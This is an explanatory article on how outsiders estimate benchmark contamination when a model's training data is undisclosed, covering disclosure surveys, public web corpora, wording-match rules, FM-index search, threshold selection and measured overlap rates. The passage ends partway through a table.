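# Estimating benchmark contamination when a model's training data is unknown

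## What benchmark contamination is and why outsiders must estimate it

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data contains a benchmark's test questions, either verbatim or in altered form. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and a model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. The score is useful as an estimate of how well the model will answer the questions users ask. A model trained on a test question and its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out, in which case its score overstates its ability.

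Most developers do not release their training text, so outsiders cannot check most current models directly for contamination and must estimate it. Some search public collections of web text, reasoning that a test question found there was probably in the undisclosed training text too. Others probe the model for signs that it trained on the questions, or compare its scores on old and new questions.

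Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the web. Post-training then uses smaller sets of curated or generated data to teach the model to follow instructions, to reason and to prefer some answers to others. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material rich in mathematics, code and question-answer pairs, then 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents, followed by post-training. A test question can enter at any stage, and the small late stages deserve as much suspicion as the large early one. Ettinger and colleagues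 kept question-answer data out of pretraining partly because such data has an outsized effect on benchmark results.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. A question first written after that date cannot itself have leaked. A model's data sources can end at different dates. The web pages in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus run to 31 December 2024, while its Wikipedia text ends in March 2023.

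*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists three of the ways test questions reach training data. Benchmark authors post their questions on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where web crawlers copy them. Other benchmarks consist of text that was already on the web, such as Wikipedia articles. Evaluators also send questions to commercial models through the developer's own service, which may store them for later training. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) adds that companies have a commercial motive to go through such inputs and retrain on the tasks where their model did badly.

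Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI reported a leading score for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and said there was no contamination. Outsiders then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones they tried. Ten problems is a small sample, and the newer ones may have been harder, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Errors like this can put the wrong model first in a comparison. Sainz and colleagues worry more that researchers will test hypotheses on a contaminated model, publish false conclusions and discard true ones.

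### Four questions that a leak raises

Someone who asks whether a benchmark has leaked may be asking any of four things about an item, meaning one test question with its reference answer:

1. Is the item on the public web?
2. Was it in this model's training data?
3. Did the model retain it?
4. Did it raise the score?

A benchmark question's presence on the web does not establish that it was in the training data, that the model retained it, or that it raised the model's score. The question may be missing from the training data because the developer crawled the web before it was posted or filtered out the page. A question that was never on the open web may still be in the training data if it came from private or post-training material. A model that processes a page once among trillions of tokens may retain no detectable trace of it. Sainz and colleagues suggest that such a model may gain nothing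 from the leak, but they call this speculation. A retained answer raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong.

Estimation methods also differ in which of the four questions they answer. Finding an item in a public corpus shows that it was on the web. A developer's own count of overlaps shows that it was in the training data. If a model can complete a test question from its first few words, that is evidence that it retained the question. Membership inference uses such traces in a model's behaviour to decide whether a given text was in its training data. Comparing scores on exposed and unexposed questions helps estimate the size of the effect but doesn't establish its cause. Even a high count of benchmark items in a public corpus therefore doesn't show whether contamination changed any model's score.

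### Leaked questions and leaked answers

How much of the item leaked also matters. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched a public corpus for the test sets of well-known benchmarks. They distinguished input contamination, where the corpus contains the question but not the answer, from input-and-label contamination, where it contains both. They judged test sets with input-and-label contamination unsuitable for measuring a model's performance.

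The form of the task largely determines which of the two is likely. QNLI, one of the benchmarks Dodge and colleagues searched for, asks whether a given sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a given question. A web corpus may well include the sentence, but the yes-or-no answer exists only in the benchmark's own files. In a summarisation benchmark the answer is prose, and if it came from a web page, an ordinary crawl will pick it up. The answers that Dodge and colleagues found had leaked this way. They saw no case in which a crawler had collected questions and answers together from an uploaded copy of the dataset, but their corpus dates from April 2019, so their finding doesn't cover later uploads.

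Leaked questions do less damage without their answers, but Dodge and colleagues warn that they can still make zero-shot and few-shot tests misleading. In these tests, the evaluator gives the model few or no worked examples and assumes that the task is new to it. Sainz and colleagues also distinguish between the test and training portions that most older benchmarks have. In their view, leaked answers from the test portion invalidate the experiment completely, whereas those from the training portion invalidate only the claim that the model did the task without practice. OpenAI, for example, stated that it had deliberately included parts of the training portions of MATH and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, in GPT-4's training data.

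A model can also find answers during the test itself, by searching the web or files it can access. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classes this as "acquired" contamination, which inspecting the training data cannot reveal.

### How little developers disclose

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) noted that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had given little or no information about their pretraining data, not even its size. Open weights, which let anyone download a model's trained parameters, do not help much. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) observed that the training sets for Llama, Mistral and Gemma stayed private and were documented only coarsely, if at all.

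A developer could largely settle the matter without releasing any text by publishing how much of each benchmark its training data contains. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues checked how many developers did so. They examined the flagship models of 30 developers, including only models with results out before 1 September 2024, and searched the papers, technical reports and company pages for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap". A model passed if its training data was public, or if the developer had reported overlap for the benchmarks it used and had clearly described the method. This was a low standard, because Zhang and colleagues did not judge whether the methods were any good. Nine models passed. Four had open training data (Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2). For the other five (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra and Apple's model), the developers had published an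 analysis or an account of their filtering, in some cases only after the researchers contacted them. Of the 21 models that failed, 20 had no published analysis. All of these models have since had successors, so the count is out of date.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had a harsher result a year later. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though the indicators had changed in between, and training data was among the most opaque topics. None of the companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, including OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, whose models had all passed in 2024. The two studies applied different standards to different models, so this does not prove that those four companies had stopped reporting.

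The most recent measurement, from August 2026, covers documents instead of companies. Angulo and colleagues wrote a coding manual, preregistered their hypotheses and rules, and gave the manual to two coders who had no part in designing it. The coders examined 41 documents: 12 system cards (the reports that developers publish with a model), 20 benchmark papers and nine reports by third-party evaluators. In each document they took the first capability score in the main text and looked for eight kinds of information about it, marking each as stated, mentioned without the required detail, absent or not applicable. For direct contamination, meaning test items in the training data, a document earned full marks if it described a check for overlap, the removal of matching text, a genuinely held-out test set, or a canary string (a unique marker that lets developers find and filter out test files).

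After three exclusions, 38 documents remained. Only two of them (5%) fully addressed direct contamination, and only 21% mentioned it at all. These rates need some qualification. The coders looked at only one score per document, so a system card that explained its overlap check for a later benchmark got no credit. Angulo and colleagues chose this rule to measure typical practice, since searching for the best passage would have made the document look better. Half the sample also consists of benchmark papers, whose authors can seldom see the training data of the models they test. Angulo and colleagues point out that "unknown" is often the truthful entry for a closed model.

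The two coders also agreed poorly. Angulo and colleagues report weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. On the 29 documents that followed the practice round, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight kinds of information, with a median of 0.21. One coder who recoded five documents blind matched their own earlier codes at 0.84. The low agreement scores are partly due to the statistic itself, since kappa drops sharply when nearly every code is "absent". On direct contamination, the coders gave the same code to 69% of documents, for a kappa of 0.33. A second statistic that is less affected by uneven codes was 0.68, above the team's registered threshold of 0.6. An author who had done no coding then settled the disputed entries. The 5% figure is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that disclosure is rare,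 since counting every mention as full disclosure would raise the rate only to 21%.

### The public corpora

Outsiders can search only text that anyone can download, and most of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2007 and releases the results as dated snapshots. Soldaini and colleagues counted 97 snapshots by February 2024, with more than 250 billion pages. Each label gives the year and week, so snapshot 2023-06 comes from early 2023, not June. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) observed in *The Pile* that most large language models took most or all of their data from Common Crawl. Because models share this source, outsiders use a public corpus as a proxy for a training corpus they cannot inspect.

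Raw snapshots are full of menus, spam and duplicates, so every team that builds a corpus from them discards most of the text. C4, the oldest corpus in the table below, was built from a single snapshot. Its makers removed, among other things, lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences and pages containing any word on a list of obscenities. Those filters cut about 1.4 trillion tokens of English text to 156 billion. Li and colleagues started with every snapshot from before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens, and kept 3.8 trillion. Two corpora built from the same source can therefore differ greatly in content.

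Some corpora also draw heavily on sources other than Common Crawl. Only about 18% of the Pile, by weight, comes from Common Crawl, and the rest includes scientific papers, books, computer code and court opinions. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) gives its closing date and lists models that used it. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes two very different versions of the RedPajama corpus. The first is a best-effort copy of the recipe that Meta published for its original LLaMA model, and the second is an enormous, mostly unfiltered collection of web pages. The Allen Institute built Dolma to pretrain its own models (*OLMo*, 2024), and Dolma 3 is its successor.

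| Corpus | Origin | Size | Last date of text | Models trained on it | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | One Common Crawl snapshot, filtered for English prose | 156 billion tokens | April 2019 | T5, Switch Transformer | Dodge and colleagues |
| The Pile | 22 sources, assembled by the research group EleutherAI | 825 GiB | Before September 2020 | GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Jurassic-1 | Gao and colleagues; Biderman and colleagues |
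| RedPajama | V1: copy of the LLaMA recipe; V2: 84 Common Crawl snapshots | V1: 1.2 trillion tokens; V2: over 100 trillion, mostly unfiltered | V1: early 2023; V2: 2023 | RedPajama-INCITE (V1); part of the data for OpenELM, OLMo and Snowflake Arctic | Weber and colleagues |
| Dolma | 25 Common Crawl snapshots plus code, papers, Reddit, books and Wikipedia | 3 trillion tokens | Early 2023 (web pages) | OLMo | Soldaini and colleagues |
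| DCLM-baseline | All of Common Crawl before 2023, heavily filtered | 3.8 trillion tokens | End of 2022 | DCLM's own 7-billion-parameter model | Li and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 | 104 Common Crawl snapshots (76% of the final mix) plus academic PDFs, code and mathematics | 5.9 trillion tokens, from a pool of 9.3 trillion | December 2024 (web pages) | Olmo 3 | Ettinger and colleagues |

For a model trained entirely on one of these corpora, searching the corpus means searching the actual pretraining data. For every other model, including all the leading commercial ones, a match means that the question was on the web by a certain date and survived one team's filters. The six corpora are also too old to contain any benchmark that first appeared in 2025 or 2026.

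## How a corpus is searched for the wording of test questions

The most direct way to look for a benchmark in a corpus is to search for the wording of its questions. The searcher first has to decide how much of an item must appear to count as found. Developers and outside researchers have used very different rules for this, so their counts are hard to compare.

### Six rules for what counts as a match

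Dodge and colleagues used the strictest rule, counting a test question as found only if C4 contained its full text, apart from differences in capitalization and punctuation. Where a question had several parts, they searched for each part separately. A full match on a long question is hardly ever a coincidence, but changing a single word is enough to prevent a match.

Most other rules break the item into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. For GPT-3, OpenAI lowercased the text, removed punctuation and flagged an item if it shared at least one word sequence of a set length with any training document. Apart from a few word puzzles, that length was 13 words for most benchmarks and as short as eight for those with brief questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each item and flagged the item if any of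 them occurred in the training data.

Other rules measure how much of the item has a match. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the rules that earlier developers had used. Google's rule for PaLM flagged an item if more than 70% of its eight-token sequences occurred in the training data. Meta's later rule for Llama 3 instead measures the share of an item's tokens that lie inside an eight-token sequence found in the pretraining corpus. It flags the item if that share passes a threshold, which varies by benchmark.

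In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for public corpora and used it to check 24 benchmarks. They slide a 50-character window along the question, one word at a time, and look up the text in each window. The overlap is the share of windows whose text occurs in the corpus. They label an item "clean" if its overlap is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. For reading-comprehension benchmarks, they search for the passage instead of the question. They leave out answers because many are a single number or a short option, which would match almost anywhere.

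A 50-character window covers about nine words, so a 33-word question yields 25 windows, one starting at each of the first 25 words. If the corpus contains 21 of them, the overlap is 21/25, or 84%, and the question is classified as dirty.

A web page might contain the whole question with only the middle word, the 17th, changed. The nine windows that include this word, which start at words 9 to 17, then fail to match. The other 16 still match, so the overlap is 16/25, or 64%, and the item is only suspicious, although any reader would recognise the page as a copy. If the last word were changed instead, only one window would fail and the overlap would be 96%.

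The table applies all six rules to the copy with the changed 17th word, treating each word as one token.

| Rule | Text looked up | Condition for flagging an item | Result for the altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | The full text, ignoring case and punctuation | The full text occurs | Not found |
| OpenAI, GPT-3 | Sequences of 8 to 13 words, ignoring case and punctuation | Any one sequence occurs | Flagged: 8 of 21 thirteen-word sequences survive |
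| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Three random 50-character strings, without spaces or symbols | Any one string occurs | Flagged about 85% of the time |
| Google, PaLM | All eight-token sequences | More than 70% of the sequences occur | Not flagged: 18 of 26, or 69% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | All eight-token sequences | The share of tokens inside matched sequences passes the benchmark's threshold | 32 of 33 tokens, or 97% |
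| Xu and colleagues | 50-character windows, one word apart, exactly as written | At least 80% of the windows occur | Suspicious: 16 of 25, or 64% |

PaLM's rule and Llama 3's rule use the same sequences but give 69% and 97%, because PaLM's rule counts sequences and Llama 3's counts tokens. The changed word breaks all eight sequences that contain it, so PaLM's rule counts all eight as unmatched. Llama 3's rule counts only the changed word as unmatched, because the words on either side of it also belong to intact sequences.

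### How to search terabytes of text

DCLM-baseline, one of the corpora that Xu and colleagues searched, holds about 17 terabytes of text. Reading all of it for each of a question's 25 windows, and again for the next question, would take far too long. Search engines for exact text therefore build an index once and use it for every query.

A common index is the suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. The indexer sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and records where each one starts. The table shows the result for "banana", with a "$" added to mark the end and sorted before every letter.

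| Row | Suffix in alphabetical order | Starts at letter | Letter just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | 7 | a |
| 2 | a$ | 6 | n |
| 3 | ana$ | 4 | n |
| 4 | anana$ | 2 | b |
| 5 | banana$ | 1 | $ |
| 6 | na$ | 5 | a |
| 7 | nana$ | 3 | a |

The suffix array is the third column. Every occurrence of a string is the start of a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other, so the two occurrences of "ana" are in rows 3 and 4. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes only about 40 halvings for a trillion characters.

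The drawback is the array's size. In a text of up to a trillion characters, the array needs about five bytes for each starting position, while the character itself usually takes one. The array and the text together therefore need roughly six times the space of the text alone, which would have been more than 270 terabytes for the 46 terabytes that Xu and colleagues wanted to search.

They used an FM-index instead, a structure that Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini introduced in 2000 and that geneticists often use to search DNA sequences. It discards most of the third column and keeps the fourth, "annb$aa", which computer scientists call the Burrows-Wheeler transform. The search reads the query backwards. For "ana" it goes as follows:

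1. The last letter of the query is "a". The suffixes that start with "a" are in rows 2 to 4.
2. The next letter to the left is "n". In rows 2 to 4, the fourth column holds "n", "n" and "b", so two of these suffixes have an "n" in front of them. These are the first and second "n" in the column, and they correspond to the first and second rows that start with "n", which are rows 6 and 7.
3. The next letter to the left is "a". Rows 6 and 7 both hold an "a" in the fourth column. Row 1 has the column's first "a", so these are the second and third. The second and third rows that start with "a" are rows 3 and 4. Two rows remain, so "ana" occurs twice.

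The step from one column to the other works because both columns list the occurrences of each letter in the same order. Rows that start with "n" are sorted by the text after the "n", and so are the "n"s in the fourth column. In general, if the current rows run from s to e and the next letter is c, the new range runs from C(c) + (number of c's above row s) + 1 to C(c) + (number of c's down to row e). Here C(c) is the number of characters in the whole text that sort before c, and the other c's are counted in the fourth column. In step 2, five characters sort before "n", no "n" lies above row 2, and two lie at or above row 4, which gives rows 6 to 7.

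The number of steps depends on the length of the query, not the size of the corpus. Counting matches requires no starting positions, but to locate them, the index stores a sample of those positions. Suppose it stores positions only for rows 1, 4 and 7. Row 4 directly gives the position of one "ana", which starts at letter 2. Row 3 has no stored position, but the letter before it is the second "n" in the column, which leads to row 7. Row 7 starts at letter 3, so row 3 starts one letter later, at letter 4. The program can also recover the surrounding text letter by letter by stepping backwards in the same way, so the original text need not be stored.

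Xu and colleagues keep one in every 32 starting positions and compress the fourth column by giving frequent characters shorter codes. Their index of 46 terabytes of text takes up about 20 terabytes, or 44% of the text's size. It covers the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. Building it took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and 75 such machines could have done it in 19 hours. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a thousand terabytes, would take 1,200 machine-days.

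Counting the occurrences of a 50-character string takes on average 0.4 seconds in the Pile and 1.7 seconds in DCLM-baseline, which is slower because its index is split into 25 pieces instead of two. If the program looks up one window at a time, a question with 25 windows takes about 44 seconds in DCLM-baseline, and a thousand such questions take about 12 hours. This is fast enough for outsiders to check new benchmarks against new snapshots as they appear.

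Because of the compression, retrieving a 3,000-character extract from DCLM-baseline takes 4.5 seconds, and searching for documents that contain two separate strings, such as a question and its answer, is impractical. To find out whether answers had leaked along with the questions, Xu and colleagues took the rarest matching window of each dirty item, retrieved the 400 characters on either side, and had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether that text contained the correct answer.

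### False positives and false negatives

A wording search can flag an item that never leaked, most easily when the question is short. For example, Xu and colleagues found "Where do you buy vegetables?", a question from the common-sense test CSQA, on a page of unrelated example sentences in DCLM-baseline. GPT-4o-mini classified only 1% to 3% of the dirty items, depending on the corpus, as accidental matches, so an 80% threshold mostly avoids the problem.

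Looser matching rules are more likely to produce false matches. Singh and colleagues found that stock phrases such as "to make every square inch of the" matched mathematics problems to training text that had nothing else in common with them. OpenAI searched for two-word sequences from word puzzles and flagged a task in which the model must reverse a string of letters, but most of the matches were palindromes such as "kayak", which need no reversing.

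Quoted source passages, such as the Wikipedia text in many reading-comprehension benchmarks, are a larger source of false alarms. OpenAI's rule for GPT-3 flagged more than 90% of the items in three such benchmarks (QuAC, SQuAD 2 and DROP), but every match its researchers inspected contained only the passage, not the questions or answers. The evaluator gives the model the passage during the test anyway, so having seen it before gives it little advantage. A high overlap for such a benchmark may mean only that the corpus includes Wikipedia.

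A wording search can also miss items that did leak. It misses the altered copy in the worked example, and it can miss copies that are formatted differently, especially if its rule does not normalise the text. The search engine of Xu and colleagues distinguishes capital from small letters, so a heading in capitals makes it miss a question. In one of their examples, the answer options of a finance question are numbered 0 to 3 in the benchmark but lettered A to D on the web page. They found the question because they searched for it without the options. If they had included the options, every window that contained a label would have failed to match. Some rules tolerate small differences. Meta's rule for Llama 2 allowed up to four mismatched tokens in a matching stretch, but Singh and colleagues point out that this covers only substitutions, so an inserted or deleted word still ends the match.

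Translation removes the shared wording altogether. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tested whether a translated leak can still raise scores. They trained four small open-weight models further on English practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. For some versions of each model, they added Arabic translations of 10%, 50% or 100% of the test questions, which a search for the English wording would not have found. They then gave every version the test in English. Accuracy rose with each increase in the share of translated questions. Between the versions with none and those with all of them, it rose from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral, from 33.2% to 43.1% for Llama, from 22.0% to 28.4% for Gemma and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen.

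The experiment shows that such leaks can matter, but it probably overstates their effect in practice. The models trained on the translations in a short, concentrated round, whereas a leaked page in a pretraining corpus is one among billions. The versions trained without leaked questions also had no other Arabic questions in their place, so some of the gain may come from extra training on Arabic questions. Results on XQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, were mixed, and Mistral's score collapsed after it trained on all the translations. A wording search also misses paraphrases in the same language, which require different methods to find.

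### Choosing the threshold by its consequences

The cut-offs of 70% and 80% are conventions and don't rest on evidence that a model benefits from a 90% overlap but not from a 60% one. Singh and colleagues proposed choosing a threshold that singles out the items on which the model does better than it should.

Their measure of this is the estimated performance gain:

estimated performance gain = accuracy on the whole benchmark − accuracy on the items not flagged

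Suppose a rule flags 300 of 1,000 items, and the model answers 80% of the flagged items and 70% of the others correctly. It has 240 + 490 = 730 correct answers, or 73% overall, so the estimated gain is 73 − 70 = 3 percentage points. The gain also equals the flagged share multiplied by the difference in accuracy (0.3 × 10 points), so even a large difference adds little to the gain if only a few items are flagged.

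The estimate depends on the threshold. Suppose those 300 items really are the leaked ones. If a stricter threshold misses 100 of them, the model's accuracy on the items counted as clean rises to 71.25%, and the estimated gain shrinks to 1.75 points. An outsider who searches a proxy corpus has the same problem whenever the proxy lacks pages that the developer used. A looser threshold might also flag 300 harmless items. If these are of average difficulty, the estimated gain stays at about 3 points but is less certain, because it rests on 400 clean items instead of 700. If they are harder than average, removing them raises accuracy on the remaining clean items and hides part of the gain.

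To balance the two errors, Singh and colleagues divide the estimated gain by its standard error, which measures chance variation in the clean score. They compute the standard error as σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the results on the whole benchmark and N is the number of clean items. In the example, σ is about 0.44. The ratio, or z-score, is 1.8 for the correct threshold, 1.1 for the strict one and 1.4 for the loose one. For each model and benchmark, they choose the threshold with the highest z-score. The formula is cautious, since a standard test comparing the 80% directly with the 70% gives a z-score of 3.3, well above the usual cutoff of about 2.

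The full procedure, called ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), also plots the estimated gain against the share of items flagged as the threshold falls. A rise in the curve means that the model does unusually well on the newly flagged items, while a fall means that the rule has begun to pick up harmless matches.

A study using ConTAM compared four matching rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models whose pretraining corpora could be searched: four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA and three of Pythia. Of the sequence lengths tested (8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens), eight worked best, because longer sequences missed items on which the models did better. For the largest LLaMA model on PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, 68% of items shared at least one eight-token sequence with the corpus but only 34% shared a ten-token one, and the items missed at ten tokens contributed to the model's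 gain from contamination. Ignoring sequences that occurred only once in the corpus also missed real cases. The results on length suggest that OpenAI's 13-word sequences were too long, which may explain why OpenAI found that contamination had little effect on GPT-3's scores.

The most reliable rule was a new one that divides the length of the longest unbroken stretch an item shares with the corpus by the length of the item. In the altered copy above, that stretch is 16 of 33 words, or 48%. Stock phrases from unrelated pages can add up to a high overlap under the other rules, but this rule counts only the longest phrase. It detected a significant gain for 54 pairs of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other three rules, and was the only rule to detect any on GSM8K and MATH (mathematics) and MBPP (programming).

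The best thresholds for this rule were low. For the largest LLaMA model, they were 8% on MMLU, 11% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. At thresholds this low, the shared text can be very short. One GSM8K problem asks about the wheels needed for 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles, and its longest match was a phrase about 73 motorcycles with a different number of cars. Singh and colleagues consider the match unlikely to be accidental, since it may come from a variant of the same problem. The two larger LLaMA models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not, but larger models also solve more problems without any leak.

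Meta adopted the approach for Llama 3 in 2024, using its eight-token rule. For each benchmark, Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain across three model sizes. The table shows some results. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of a passage, and Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google.

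| Benchmark | Items flagged | Estimated gain, 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 points | 36.0 points | 41.0 points |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The share of flagged items is a poor predictor of how much contamination raises a score. The rule flagged about half the items in both PIQA and Natural Questions, yet the estimated gain was about 8 points on PIQA and 1 point on Natural Questions. Meta could not estimate the gain for MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval or MBPP, because even high thresholds left too few clean items for a comparison. These were among the benchmarks that developers cited most at the time.

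The figure for BIG-Bench Hard needs particular caution because only 5% of its items counted as clean. The benchmark combines many different tasks, some of which repeat the same phrases from item to item, so the few clean items may come largely from other, harder tasks. The HellaSwag and PIQA figures are weak for a different reason. Singh and colleagues scored these questions by checking which of the given endings the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer. Any page that happens to contain part of the correct ending can raise that ending's probability, even if the page is unrelated to the benchmark, and Singh and colleagues doubt that all such matches should count as contamination.

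### Whether flagged items are simply easier

Estimated performance gain is a correlation. The model does better on items whose wording occurs in the corpus, but this could happen without contamination, because text that appears often on the web tends to concern familiar subjects, and questions about familiar subjects are easier. Choosing the threshold that yields the strongest result makes this problem worse, since a search for the largest difference will also pick up differences in difficulty. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a careless search through many rules could settle on one that merely selects easy items.

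OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-3. Its rule flagged 29% of the questions in PIQA, and accuracy on the remaining questions was 3 points lower than on the whole benchmark. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. OpenAI therefore suspected that the PIQA questions copied from websites were easier, but it could not prove this and marked the score with an asterisk.

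This comparison between model sizes is the most useful check available without retraining. If flagged items are merely easier, small models should find them easier too, whereas a gain from memorised text should usually grow with the model's size. Llama 3's gains on HellaSwag and PIQA barely change between 8 and 405 billion parameters, so they look more like a difference in difficulty. However, a large model may memorise more without gaining more, because it already answers most of the clean items correctly and has little room to improve. Singh and colleagues offer this explanation for several benchmarks on which the larger LLaMA models gained less than the smaller ones. A gain that grows with size does not prove memorisation either, since larger models may improve faster on one type of question than on another.

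Singh and colleagues also argue that a rule that only selected easy items would be unlikely to work across many unrelated benchmarks, as their longest-stretch rule did. This makes pure coincidence less likely, but the objection remains because familiar subjects could be easier on every benchmark. Training the same model twice, with and without the matching text, and comparing the scores would settle the question, but this is prohibitively expensive at full scale. Singh and colleagues cite one study that did it with models of 124 million parameters and found modest gains from contamination. Since the effect seems to vary with model size, that result is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

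## How much benchmark text the public corpora contain

Researchers have found anywhere from none to all of a benchmark's test items in public corpora. Much of this range reflects real differences between benchmarks and between corpora, but some of it comes from differences in the researchers' search rules.

### Early searches of C4, the Pile, RedPajama and Dolma

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the full text of test items. For benchmarks where the model has to write text, they looked for the reference answer. C4 contained 15.5% of the summaries in XSum, which are one-sentence summaries of news articles, and 24.9% of the short summaries of Reddit posts in TIFU. It contained only 1.9% of TIFU's long summaries, probably because a longer text is more likely to differ somewhere from the copy on the web. For GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, they looked for the questions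 without the answers. They found between 1.8% and 53.6% of these, and both the lowest and highest figures came from parts of one test, QNLI.

In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) searched four of the ten corpora they analysed for benchmarks: C4, the Pile, the first version of RedPajama, and OSCAR, which is also drawn from Common Crawl. They used 82 test sets whose items have at least two parts, such as a pair of sentences to compare. They counted an item as found if a single document contained the exact text of all its parts, in any order and any distance apart. Requiring two parts makes a chance match less likely, since one sentence can easily turn up on an unrelated page. They ignored the answers, because the same answer may be a word in one copy of a dataset and a number in another.

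Only 15 of the 82 test sets had at least 5% of their items in any of the four corpora, and a few of those 15 are the same questions under two names. When a test set did leak, a corpus often contained much of it. Soldaini and colleagues later used the same search tool on Dolma and found far more benchmark text. The table shows the share of test items found in each corpus.

| Test set | Task | C4 | The Pile | RedPajama | Dolma |
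|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 0.6% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |
| SICK | Judge how two sentences relate | 0.3% | 4.8% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Decide what a pronoun refers to | 29.3% | 32.2% | 58.2% | 100% |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 64.4% | 18.6% | 60.2% | Over 90% |
| SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.04% | 1.1% | 1.2% | Over 90% |
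| HumanEval | Write a short program | 0% | 0% | 0% | Over 90% |

Because the tool was the same, most of the variation along each row should reflect differences between the corpora. Soldaini and colleagues traced many of Dolma's copies to its code section, since public GitHub repositories often include the test sets that their programs use. RedPajama and the Pile also contain code from GitHub, but neither contained any of HumanEval. The Pile's data was collected before OpenAI published HumanEval in July 2021. RedPajama probably lacks it because its makers used a different collection of repositories. We therefore can't tell whether a developer's training data included a particular test set just from knowing that it included "code from GitHub".

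Unlike most benchmarks, WiC has a high match rate in C4, which has no code section. Its sentences come largely from dictionaries, and a dictionary page may list several example sentences for the same word. Such pages probably account for many of the matches. These pages could still help a model, since dictionaries group their examples by sense, which is what WiC tests.

Few developers still report scores on most of these test sets. The early searches still show how much the choice of corpus matters, but they reveal little about the benchmarks in use today.

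### Newer benchmarks in the Pile and DCLM-baseline

In 2025, Xu and colleagues searched public corpora for up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks, many of which developers were then using to advertise new models. For nine of the benchmarks, the table gives the share of items that were dirty (an overlap of 80% or more) in the Pile and in DCLM-baseline, and the share that were suspicious (at least 20% but less than 80%) in DCLM-baseline.

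| Benchmark | Year | Origin of the text | Dirty, the Pile | Dirty, DCLM-baseline | Suspicious, DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2016 | Wikipedia passages | 2.8% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 2018 | School exams | 1.4% | 32.6% | 0.4% |
| MMLU (general and academic knowledge) | 2020 | Exams and practice questions, largely from the web | 13.2% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
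| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 2018 | Crowdworkers | 10.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 2019 | Crowdworkers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 2019 | Video captions and how-to articles | 0% | 0% | 34.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2021 | OpenAI researchers | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2021 | Hired problem writers | 0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
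| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2023 | Specialists in each field | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |

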